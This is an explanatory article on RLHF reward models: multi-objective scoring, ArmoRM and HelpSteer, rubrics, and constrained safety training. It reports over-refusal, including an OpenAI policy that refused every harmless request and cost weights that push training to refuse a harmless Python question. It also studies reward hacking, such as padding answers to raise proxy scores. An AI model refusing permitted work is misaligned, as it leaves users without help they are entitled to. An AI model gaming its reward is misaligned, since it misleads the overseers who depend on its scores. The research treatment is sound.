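# Multi-objective reward models in RLHF, and the problem of evaluating a policy with the reward that trained it

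## What is a reward model, and how is a language model trained on one?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it for qualities that people recognise easily but struggle to define with rules, such as helpfulness and tact. A second model, called a reward model, takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number that estimates how a person would judge the answer. Training then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher.

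Language models need this kind of training because pretraining teaches them only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text, mostly from the web. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows the result with Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pretrained version names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and some facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which was trained with RLHF and other methods after pretraining, gives the name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

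The standard recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT. Contractors first wrote sample answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Contractors then ranked the models' answers, and the team trained a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the fine-tuned model to raise its scores under the reward model.

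Developers in 2026 add many more stages to this core process. One major stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer to a mathematics or coding problem, so the developer does not need a reward model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* that such checks do not cover helpfulness, safety, tone or style. Developers still need a reward learned from judgements for those qualities.

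### From comparisons to a score

A reward model is trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, two answers, and a record of which answer a person preferred. Picking the better of two answers is usually much easier than writing the ideal one.

Liu and colleagues take a pair of answers from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, said this was as of its last update, and suggested checking a recent source. The person preferred GPT-4's answer, but the pair doesn't include the reason. That answer is more up to date, more cautious and many times longer, and a reward model could fit this pair by rewarding any of those features. Distinguishing between them requires other pairs, in which a long answer lost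 or a cautious one was wrong.

About 40 contractors labelled the data for InstructGPT. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. The reward model's training set covered 33,000 prompts. The labels were noisy, and contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. The team also trained reward models on some contractors' labels and tested them on the other contractors' labels. These models predicted the choices of contractors whose labels were not used in training 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for those whose labels were.

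To turn pairs into scores, developers borrow a statistical model of contests that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each competitor has a hidden positive strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, and strength is the exponential of the score, then

P(A beats B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b))) = σ(a − b)

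where σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss, the quantity that training drives down, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made:

loss = −log σ(score of the preferred answer − score of the rejected answer)

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5. The predicted probability that a person prefers A is σ(2.0 − 0.5), or about 82%. If the person did prefer A, the loss is about 0.20, and training pushes the two scores further apart. If the person preferred B, the loss is about 1.70, and training pushes the scores towards each other more than four times as strongly. Repeating these updates over many thousands of pairs produces a scoring function.

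The loss depends only on differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would have given the same 82%. The data therefore do not fix the zero point of the scale, and a score of 2.0 means nothing by itself. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero by convention, shifting all scores so that the contractors' own sample answers averaged zero.

Developers usually build a reward model by replacing the last layer of a language model with one that outputs a single number. A multi-objective reward model outputs several numbers, one for each quality it scores, such as helpfulness or safety.

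### Training the language model on the score

In reinforcement learning, the thing under training is a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability. Here the policy is the language model and the action is a whole answer. One prompt, one answer and one score make up a complete round. Write x for the prompt, y for the answer, r(x, y) for the reward model's score, π(y|x) for the probability that the policy gives to the answer, and π₀(y|x) for the probability that the starting model gave to it. Training looks for the policy with the highest average value of

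r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

over prompts and the policy's own answers. The first term is the reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and its average, leaving β aside, is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The developer chooses β, the price of moving. With β at 0.1, an answer that the policy gives twenty times as often as the starting model did costs about 0.3 points. If that answer scores 1.5 points above its rivals, the move pays.

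In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts and gave two reasons for penalising movement away from the starting model. The penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer. It also keeps the answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are more reliable.

Liu and colleagues give the exact solution to this objective. The best policy's probability for each answer is the starting model's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. A 1.5-point lead in reward multiplies an answer's odds against its rival by about 4.5 when β is 1, and by more than three million when β is 0.1. The effect is the same whether the lead comes from an error in the reward model or from the answer really being better.

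Developers can't compute that solution directly, because they would have to score every possible answer. Instead, they sample answers and work from those. Three procedures for doing this are common in the literature.

- **Proximal policy optimisation (PPO)**, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, samples answers from the policy and scores them. A further network, the value model, estimates what score to expect. PPO then makes answers that beat the estimate more probable and answers that fall short less probable. It limits the size of each update, so that one batch of scores cannot move the policy far.
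- **Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO)** does without the value model, which, as *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) notes, is often as large as the policy itself. Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced GRPO as a variant of PPO that needs less memory. It samples a group of answers to one prompt and compares each score with the group's mean. If four answers score 1, 2, 3 and 6, the mean is 3, so the last answer becomes more probable and the first two less so. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the full objective, which keeps PPO's limit on updates and the KL penalty.
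- **Best-of-n** leaves the policy as it is. It samples n answers, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. A larger n gives more chances of finding a good answer. It also gives more chances of finding a bad one that the reward model overrates.

The costs differ a good deal, but in each procedure the score alone settles which answer counts as better.

### What people want, the reward model, and the policy

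The true utility, the reward model and the policy are easy to confuse. The true utility, as Liu and colleagues call it, is the quality people want from an answer, which nobody can observe directly. The reward model is an estimate of that quality, fitted to a limited number of noisy comparisons. The policy is the language model produced by optimising against that estimate. The exact reward that the policy was optimised to increase is its training reward, also called the proxy reward.

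When users asked for something harmful, the contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluation, the researchers told contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because that was what the team cared about. Even a reward model that matched the training labels perfectly would therefore have measured something other than what the team wanted.

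Developers usually test a reward model on pairs of answers similar to those it was trained on. But optimising the policy against the reward model changes which answers the policy produces, and some of the new ones may be rare in the preference data or missing from it. A good test result doesn't guarantee that the reward model will score those answers accurately.

### Reward hacking

When optimisation finds answers that score well without being correspondingly good, researchers speak of reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea its first formal definition. Let J(π) be the average reward that a policy π collects. A proxy reward and a true reward are "hackable" if there are two policies, π and π′, that they rank in opposite orders:

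J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Moving from π to π′ then increases the proxy reward but reduces the true reward. The paper's example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room equally, but the proxy rewards only the attic. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner, while cleaning only the bedroom and kitchen earns 0 and is worth 2. If the proxy rewarded both the attic and the bedroom, no set of clean rooms would score higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner. An incomplete proxy can therefore be safe, but small changes in what it leaves out can make it unsafe.

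In language models, a common example is length. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to make small edits that improved summaries. When the edit also shortened the summary, human evaluators preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the team's 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. If one policy writes concise summaries and another writes the same summaries with padding, the pair meets the definition when the reward model ranks the padded policy higher and readers rank it lower.

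Extra length becomes reward hacking only when it keeps raising the score without further benefit to readers. The policies in that study learned to write longer summaries, and people liked them partly for their length. After the team controlled for length, people's preference for the policy's summaries over human-written ones fell by about 5 percentage points, but they still chose the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries about 65% of the time.

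Skalse and colleagues proved that, across all policies that choose their actions probabilistically, two rewards fail to meet the formal definition of hackability only if one of them is constant or both rank every policy identically. They conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable. But they stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, since a training run passes through only a few of the possible policies and may never include two that the rewards rank in opposite order.

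Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a different test in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). They argued that a definition should exclude proxies that were never related to the true reward, and should specify how bad the outcome must be. As restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), their definition first requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under the starting policy. Hacking then occurs if the policy that maximises the proxy has a lower true reward than the starting policy. A policy that pads its summaries but still has a higher true reward than the starting policy does not count as hacking under this definition. It does under the 2022 definition, because the proxy ranks it above a more concise policy and the true reward ranks it below. Both definitions depend on the true reward, which the training score cannot provide.

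Skalse and colleagues concluded that developers should use a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validate the policy before deploying it. Ouyang and colleagues used human graders for this validation. Contractors compared answers to prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training, and a separate group who had labelled none of the training data repeated the comparison. Human grading is slow and expensive, while the reward model is already available after training and can grade any number of answers at little cost. But every update to the policy was meant to raise the reward model's score, so it is unclear whether that score is a fair test of the policy.

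## How is a reward model with several objectives built?

A preference label records which answer a rater preferred, but not by how much. If a rater scores one pair of answers 1 and 5 and another pair 2 and 3, both pairs produce the same preference label. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) used this example in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* to argue for training a reward model on the ratings themselves. Their model, ArmoRM (Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model), predicts 19 ratings for each answer and combines them into one score.

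The label also doesn't record the reason for the choice, so a reward model can learn to reward length instead of quality. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with separate human ratings for verbosity and helpfulness, so that a model can learn to tell the two apart.

### Rating data

NVIDIA's HelpSteer dataset contains 37,000 answers that people rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Its successor, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), is smaller, but NVIDIA checked it more carefully. About 1,000 hired annotators rated two answers to each of 10,681 prompts on the same five qualities, from 0 to 4. At least three people rated each answer.

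The annotators' guidelines include a prompt that quotes a paragraph about a pop song and asks whether it contains religious comments, yes or no. The answer "No" gets 4 for helpfulness, 4 for correctness and 0 for verbosity. An answer in a full sentence gets 3 for helpfulness, 4 for correctness and 2 for verbosity. The ratings show that both answers are correct and that the first is only slightly more helpful, whereas a preference label would record only that the first was preferred.

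Raters agreed more about helpfulness than about coherence or complexity. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. Agreement on helpfulness began at 0.465. Clearer guidelines and extra checks raised it to 0.706, and filtering raised it to 0.791. Coherence and complexity reached only about 0.43, so a model learns to predict them from noisier labels. Some of the agreement comes from the filtering, which removed answers whose helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points. Overall, the project excluded about half of all annotations.

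Ratings with different names may measure nearly the same thing. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.943, so either one accounts for about 89% of the variation in the other. Verbosity and helpfulness have a correlation of only 0.06, so a model trained on this dataset would gain little from using length to predict helpfulness.

UltraFeedback, another widely used dataset, has ratings from GPT-4 instead of people. The ratings cover instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, plus an overall score. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, objected that such data can be no better than GPT-4's judgement, and that GPT-4 tends to prefer its own answers and those of models trained to imitate it.

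HelpSteer3-Preference drops separate attribute ratings. It has 40,476 samples, and more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions worked on it. Annotators gave each pair of answers a single judgement from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with a sentence or two of explanation. This scale still distinguishes a pair that would be rated 1 and 5 from one that would be rated 2 and 3, but it does not score correctness or verbosity separately. Researchers who want many attributes still use older data. For example, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained the multi-attribute model in *Diffusion Reward Models* on the 569,000 samples assembled for ArmoRM.

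### Predicting several ratings at once

To build ArmoRM, the team started from a version of Llama-3 8B, a Meta language model with 8 billion parameters, that other researchers had already trained as a single-score reward model. They removed its output layer. What remains, the backbone, reads a prompt and an answer and produces a long list of numbers that represents them. Write f(x, y) for that list. A new linear layer W, called a regression head, turns it into 19 scores. If r is the list of ratings that the answer actually received, the loss is the squared error:

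loss = ‖Wᵀ f(x, y) − r‖²

The team froze the backbone, leaving it unchanged during training, and fitted only W by ordinary linear regression on a CPU.

The ratings came from eight datasets. HelpSteer and UltraFeedback supplied five objectives each, and a dataset of graded programming answers supplied five more, such as readability and style. Of the other four objectives, one records whether an answer is safe and three are general quality scores. The datasets used different scales, so the team rescaled every rating to between 0 and 1. No answer had all 19 ratings, so the team left the missing ones out of the loss. The team kept similar objectives separate, including two called helpfulness, because different judges had applied different guidelines.

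NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 reward models have the same kind of head with five outputs. Their developers argue that ratings also fix the zero point, which comparisons do not determine. A model trained on ratings scores answers on a common scale, where a 4 is meant to be better than a 2 even when the answers respond to different prompts.

### From several scores to one

Reinforcement learning needs a single number for each answer. Turning several scores into one is called scalarisation, and the usual method is a weighted sum. For example, answer A might score 0.80 for helpfulness and 0.30 for safety, while answer B scores 0.50 and 0.95.

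| Weights (helpfulness, safety) | Answer A | Answer B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.59 | A |
| 0.3, 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.815 | B |

The answers switch order when the weight on safety passes about 0.32. The answers and their scores on each objective are the same in both rows, so the weights alone determine which answer training makes more probable.

The simplest choice is to fix the weights in advance. When Wang, Dong and colleagues trained a policy with PPO, they used

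reward = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

and then standardised the result. Helpfulness and correctness, which are nearly the same quantity in their data, carry about three quarters of the total weight. The team chose these weights because they best separated good answers from bad ones on RewardBench, a public test of reward models. When the team reported that model's RewardBench score, it used two further weights, 0.55 for complexity and −0.4 for verbosity. The reward used in training therefore had no charge for wordiness, although the version used for the benchmark did. In this case the policy's answers did not grow: they averaged 1,497 characters, against 1,514 before PPO.

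Fixed weights apply the same trade-off to every prompt. Wang, Xiong and colleagues considered this too rigid, since safety should count heavily when a prompt could lead to a dangerous answer and little when it is a request for help with mathematics. ArmoRM therefore computes its weights from the prompt, after correcting the scores for verbosity.

**The verbosity correction.** Most of ArmoRM's scores rise with verbosity. A negative weight on verbosity could offset this, but ArmoRM's design allows only weights of zero or more. The team instead subtracted a share of the verbosity score from each of the others:

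r′ᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢ · r_verbosity

Each λᵢ was chosen so that the corrected score had no rank correlation with the verbosity score across the answers in UltraFeedback. If λ is 0.4 for helpfulness, a wordy answer that scores 0.70 for helpfulness and 0.50 for verbosity drops to 0.70 − 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.50. A concise answer that scores 0.65 and 0.20 drops only to 0.57, so it now ranks higher.

The correction removes the average relationship with verbosity in one dataset, which may differ from the relationship in a new policy's answers. It also relies on the model's own estimate of verbosity rather than a word count. NVIDIA's guidelines treat an answer as verbose whether repetition or useful detail made it long, so answers that are long for good reason lose points too.

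**The gate.** A small neural network, called a gating network, takes the backbone's representation of the prompt and outputs 19 weights. Its last step, a softmax, makes all of them positive and makes them add up to one. With g(x) for the weights, the final score is

R(x, y) = g₁(x) · r′₁(x, y) + … + g₁₉(x) · r′₁₉(x, y)

The team trained the gate on ten datasets of preference pairs, using the Bradley–Terry loss, and left everything else unchanged. The loss first multiplies R by an adjustable factor, which began at 100. This factor is needed because the scores lie in a narrow range. Without it, a response that scored 0.1 higher than another would have only a 52% predicted chance of being preferred. With a factor of 100, a difference of 0.02 gives an 88% chance.

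ArmoRM's gate learns the weights that best predict the preferences in its training pairs, rather than using weights set by hand. Pairwise preferences, which lose the ratings' detail, therefore still determine how the ratings count. It helps that the gate reads only the prompt, because a policy then cannot change the weights by changing its answer.

Other developers have borrowed the idea. *Mecellem Models* (2026), a project on Turkish legal language, includes a reward model that scores legal quality on five measures and a gate that adjusts their weights to the area of law or type of question. In image generation, *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes gates that are easier to interpret. One of its rewards penalises images that break the constraints in a prompt. If a prompt asks only for a country road in an Impressionist style,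 the model should not be penalised for adding flowers. Before training, a language model labels each prompt as strict, neutral or open, and the label determines how the constraint reward applies. A developer can inspect and correct these labels one at a time, which is much harder to do with 19 learned weights.

### How accurate are these models?

RewardBench contains 2,985 tasks, each with a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. A reward model succeeds at a task if it gives the better answer the higher score. In June 2024 ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the single-score model on the same Llama-3 8B base.

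| RewardBench category | ArmoRM | Single-score model |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 96.9 | 99.4 |
| Chat Hard | 76.8 | 65.1 |
| Safety | 92.2 | 87.8 |
| Reasoning | 97.3 | 86.4 |
| Prior sets (half weight) | 74.3 | 74.9 |
| Overall | 89.0 | 83.6 |

Nearly all of the gain came from hard chat prompts, reasoning and safety. It is unclear how much of it the separate scores produced, because ArmoRM took its backbone from the single-score model in the table and was then trained on eight rating datasets and ten preference datasets. Wang, Zeng and colleagues also note that GPT-4 decided which answers counted as correct for some Chat Hard prompts, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's judgements. ArmoRM's training data include GPT-4's ratings from UltraFeedback.

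At the time, ArmoRM came close to the 89.3 scored by NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 model, which has about forty times as many parameters. By September 2025, ArmoRM had fallen to 24th on the RewardBench leaderboard, according to *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026). *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) leaves out the prior sets and reports scores of 90.8 for ArmoRM and 93.1 and 93.6 for two newer models of the same size.

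The best models now exceed 95% on RewardBench, so researchers have moved to harder tests. On most tasks in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four. The top model in the paper's results is Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a single-score model, at 84.1. On RM-Bench, which tests whether style misleads a reward model, *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists another version of the Skywork model at 96.0 and NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter multi-attribute reward model at 69.5. Systems that grade with written criteria score closer to the Skywork models. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports averages over three benchmarks of 85.6 for the Skywork model that leads RewardBench 2 and 83.8 for Auto-Rubric, which uses a 32-billion-parameter language model.

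A reward model can rank answers accurately without separate scores. The tables don't show whether separate scores help when everything else is equal, because the models differ in their training data as well as their outputs. A high ranking also doesn't guarantee a good policy. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models for PPO and found that high-scoring ones often failed to improve the policy when they had been built from a different starting model than the policy.

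### Separate models and rubrics

A developer can also train a separate model for each quality. Each model can then have its own data, and the developer can replace one without retraining the rest. The drawback is that several models must run on every answer. Safety training often works this way, combining the reward for helpfulness with either a cost model that scores harm or a set of rule-based rewards.

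Models trained separately score on different scales, so adding their scores can let one model dominate by accident. NVIDIA's researchers avoided this when they selected plausible assistant replies for the earlier turns of conversations in HelpSteer2. For each turn, they sampled 16 candidates and ranked them three times: with a reward model for consistency with the rest of the conversation, with a language model that estimated how well the user's next message followed, and with a reward model for general helpfulness and safety. They kept the candidate with the best average rank. Ranks are always comparable, but like preference labels, they don't record how much better one candidate is than another.

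Some designs fall between one shared head and several complete models. *IntelliAsk* (2026) trains models to ask good questions about research papers. Its reward model passes the output of one frozen language model to a small independent network for each quality, including effort, evidence and grounding. Researchers have also trained a single-score head and a multi-attribute head together on one backbone.

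All of these models give one number for each quality, which hides disagreement between raters. If half the raters give an answer 0 and half give it 4, the average is the same as if everyone had given it 2. Wang, He and colleagues replaced ArmoRM's linear layer with a diffusion model, a network that starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a list of scores. Repeating the process gives a spread of plausible scores, which tended to split into more distinct clusters where human raters disagreed more. With the same data and backbone, the diffusion model matched or beat ArmoRM's design on five benchmarks. To produce a reward for ordinary training, though, the team averaged the scores across samples and qualities into one number.

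A rubric drops the fixed list of qualities altogether. It is a set of weighted criteria written for one prompt, and a language model acting as judge marks each criterion as met or not met. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, write the criteria as c₁, c₂ and so on, each worth 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not, with weights w₁, w₂ and so on. With positive weights, the weighted average is

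r(x, y) = Σⱼ wⱼ · cⱼ(x, y) / Σⱼ wⱼ

Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 5 points for listing signs of an emergency, 3 for asking about current medicines and 2 for plain language. An answer that meets the first and last criteria has the scores (1, 0, 1) and a reward of (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7. As in ArmoRM, the weights depend on the prompt, but here anyone can read them in the rubric. However, someone has to write a rubric for every prompt, and a language model has to grade every answer.

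Many developers do not score each criterion separately. In *Judging the Judges*, the judge read the whole rubric and returned one overall rating, which left no record of how much each criterion counted. The researchers trained the same 4-billion-parameter model with the same rubrics under five judges. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, the resulting policies scored between 0.296 and 0.339, compared with 0.257 for the model before training. The gap between the highest and lowest of the five scores was about as large as the smallest improvement from training. Because the choice of judge affects the result this much, a published rubric does not fully specify a reward unless the judge is published too.

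### What the separate scores explain

ArmoRM's final score is a weighted sum, so a developer can calculate exactly how much each objective contributes. In the earlier example with weights of 0.3 and 0.7, answer B's 0.815 consists of 0.15 from helpfulness and 0.665 from safety. Wang, Xiong and colleagues imagine a score that comes 40% from helpfulness and 60% from length. A developer who saw that split would know the reward favoured length and could change the weights.

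The arithmetic does not explain the 19 scores themselves. It cannot show why an answer got 0.95 for safety, or whether that number reflects safety in answers unlike the training data. The names of the scores come from the datasets, and all 19 scores are computed linearly from one representation, which its original developers trained to predict overall preference. Checking whether a score measures the quality it is named after requires a separate test. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) introduces one that covers harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity individually, with harm graded from none to severe.

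*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compares the internals of ArmoRM with those of an earlier Skywork model that gives a single score. Each model has 32 layers, and each layer has two parts that add to the final representation. One method, attribution, calculates how much each of the 64 parts adds to the reward. Another, patching, tests a part's causal effect by running the model on the preferred answer, replacing that part's output with its output for the rejected answer, and measuring how much the reward changes.

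The two methods would rank a model's parts similarly if attribution identified the ones that matter, but their average rank correlation was −0.027 for ArmoRM and −0.256 for the Skywork model, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For one helpfulness pair, the Skywork model's last layers added the most to the reward, but replacing the output of its earliest layers changed the reward far more. The evidence is thin, since each average covers only three preference pairs. It gives no reason, though, to think that separate outputs make a reward model's inner workings easy to interpret.

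ArmoRM differed from the Skywork model in one respect. For each of four qualities (helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity), Nadaf listed the ten parts that added most to the reward on test pairs, then measured how much the lists overlapped, with 1 meaning identical lists. The overlap was 0.82 to 1.00 for the Skywork model and 0.43 to 0.67 for ArmoRM, and Nadaf concludes that ArmoRM relies on different parts for different qualities. But the analysis replaced the gate with a plain average of all 19 outputs, so it describes a score that ArmoRM does not produce. It also does not compare the helpfulness output with the safety output, although the software can extract each separately.

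## How is safety traded against helpfulness during training?

When someone asks for help with a crime, the safest answer is often a refusal, which is also the least helpful. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One answer refuses and mentions the legal risks, while the other follows the instruction fully and is well organized. Raters should prefer the second answer for helpfulness and the first for harmlessness.

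A refusal counts as safe even when the request was harmless, as when a user asks how to kill a Python process, which only means stopping a program. Researchers call refusing such requests over-refusal, and developers can cause it by accident. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar et al., 2024) describes a policy that OpenAI trained with human safety ratings. The first version of the policy had a perfect safety score but refused every harmless request in the evaluation set.

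### A fixed weight on harm

The simplest way to balance the two goals is to subtract a multiple of a cost model's harm score from the helpfulness reward. Write R(x, y) for the helpfulness of answer y to prompt x, C(x, y) for its cost, and ν for the weight on cost:

reward = R(x, y) − ν · C(x, y)

In *Safe RLHF*, harmful answers should have costs above zero, and harmless answers should have costs below zero. Suppose a full answer to a harmful request has a reward of R = 3 and a cost of C = 2, and a refusal has R = 0.5 and C = −2. For the question about Python, suppose a full answer has R = 3 and C = −1, and a refusal has R = −1 and C = −3.

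| Weight ν | Harmful request: full answer | Harmful request: refusal | Python question: full answer | Python question: refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | −7.0 | 10.5 | 8.0 | 14.0 |

With a weight of 0.5, training favours the full answer to the harmful request. With a weight of 5, it favours refusing the Python question, because a lower cost still raises the sum even when both answers are safe. Only weights between 0.625 and 2 give the right result for both prompts. Another harmful request might need a weight above 2, and then no single weight would work for all three prompts.

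Dai and colleagues tested seven weights: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with those of the starting model, Alpaca-7B, for helpfulness and for harmlessness. The two lowest weights improved helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and the three highest did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 avoided both extremes, but those policies still improved less than one trained with the team's method, which adjusts the weight during training.

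### Safe RLHF's limit on average cost

Safe RLHF separates helpfulness from safety when people label the data. Seventy crowdworkers first marked each answer as safe or unsafe. An answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech, privacy violation and self-harm. The crowdworkers then ranked answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed on 69.00% of the helpfulness judgements and 66.53% of the safety judgements. When the team asked for a single overall preference instead, agreement was 61.65%.

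The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The cost model learns from both the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. For a pair in which answer h is more harmful than answer l, its loss is

loss = −log σ(C(h) − C(l)) − log σ(s_h · C(h)) − log σ(s_l · C(l))

where s is +1 for an answer labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, which pushes the more harmful answer's cost above the other's. The other two terms push unsafe answers above zero and safe answers below it. For example, a safe answer with a cost of 2 adds 2.13 to the loss through its label, while a safe answer with a cost of −2 adds only 0.13. The labels therefore make zero the boundary between safe and unsafe.

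Ideally, every answer the policy could give would have a cost of zero or less. As *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains, this is hard to achieve with neural networks because the limit would apply to every possible response. Safe RLHF limits the average instead:

maximise the average of R, subject to (average of C) + d ≤ 0

The developer chooses d. If d is 3, the average cost must be −3 or lower.

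To enforce the limit, Safe RLHF uses the Lagrangian method, which turns a constraint into a penalty with an adjustable weight. The policy trains to increase

average R − λ · (average C + d)

and the weight λ, called the Lagrange multiplier, changes as training proceeds:

ln(new λ) = ln λ + α · λ · (average C + d)

α sets how fast λ changes. In the third round of training, the team used d = 3 and α = 0.04, and λ started at 1. Suppose the average cost is −1, which is 2 above the limit of −3. Then ln λ rises from 0 to 0.08, and λ becomes 1.083. If the average cost then falls to −5, which is 2 below the limit, λ drops to about 0.993. The team used a moving average of the cost so that one unusual batch would not change λ much.

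At any moment, the Lagrangian objective is still a weighted sum, with the same weight λ for every prompt. In theory, a developer who knew the final value of λ could use it as a fixed weight and reach the same best policy. The Lagrangian method's advantage is that the developer sets a limit on average cost, and training searches for the weight that meets it.

The team ran three rounds of training. Before the second and third, they red-teamed the model, searching for prompts that still produced harmful answers and adding them to the data. On a set of evaluation prompts, crowdworkers marked 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers as harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final policy's. Human evaluators also rated the final policy 364 Elo points higher than Alpaca-7B for helpfulness, which would normally mean they prefer its answers about 89% of the time.

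Human judgements are stronger evidence than a low average cost. But they don't isolate the effect of the constraint, since the policy also gained new data in each round. The result also depends on the project's own prompts and definition of harm.

Meeting the constraint guarantees only that the cost model's scores average below the chosen limit on the prompts used to check it. People might still judge many of the answers harmful, because the cost model makes mistakes. On test data, the third-round cost model correctly classified 85.88% of answers as safe or harmful, with zero as the dividing line.

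### What a limit on the average allows

Even with a perfect cost model, a limit on average cost could allow harmful answers, because very safe answers can offset them. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" and give an example with two prompts. One answer has a cost of −10 and the other a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero, but the second answer is unsafe. In one experiment, the starting model met the limit on average, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training with the average constraint did not make it safer.

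Their method, RePO, replaces each cost C with max(C, 0), so a very safe answer counts as zero and cannot offset an unsafe one. In the two-prompt example, the average becomes 2.5, which exceeds the limit. Replacing the costs also removes the incentive to refuse the Python question in the earlier table, because the full answer and the refusal both have a cost of zero. RePO trains the policy only for helpfulness on safe answers and adds the penalty only on unsafe ones.

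| Policy, starting from Alpaca-7B | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |

Safe RLHF's average cost is far below zero, yet its cost model still scores 9.42% of the answers as unsafe. RePO reduces that share to 3.92%. Its formal goal is a cost of zero or less for every answer, but its penalty doesn't fully achieve this.

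GPT-4's figures are much lower for all three policies, partly because GPT-4 mostly graded answers to a different set of prompts. The comparison between policies is more informative. RePO is ahead of Safe RLHF by 5.5 percentage points under the cost model and by 20.9 under GPT-4, so its advantage does not depend on the cost model used in training.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the average cost with a comparison of the full distribution of costs. If each model's costs are sorted from lowest to highest, and the new policy's cost is no higher than the starting model's at any rank, the new policy is safer in a much stronger sense than having a lower average. Statisticians call this relationship first-order stochastic dominance.

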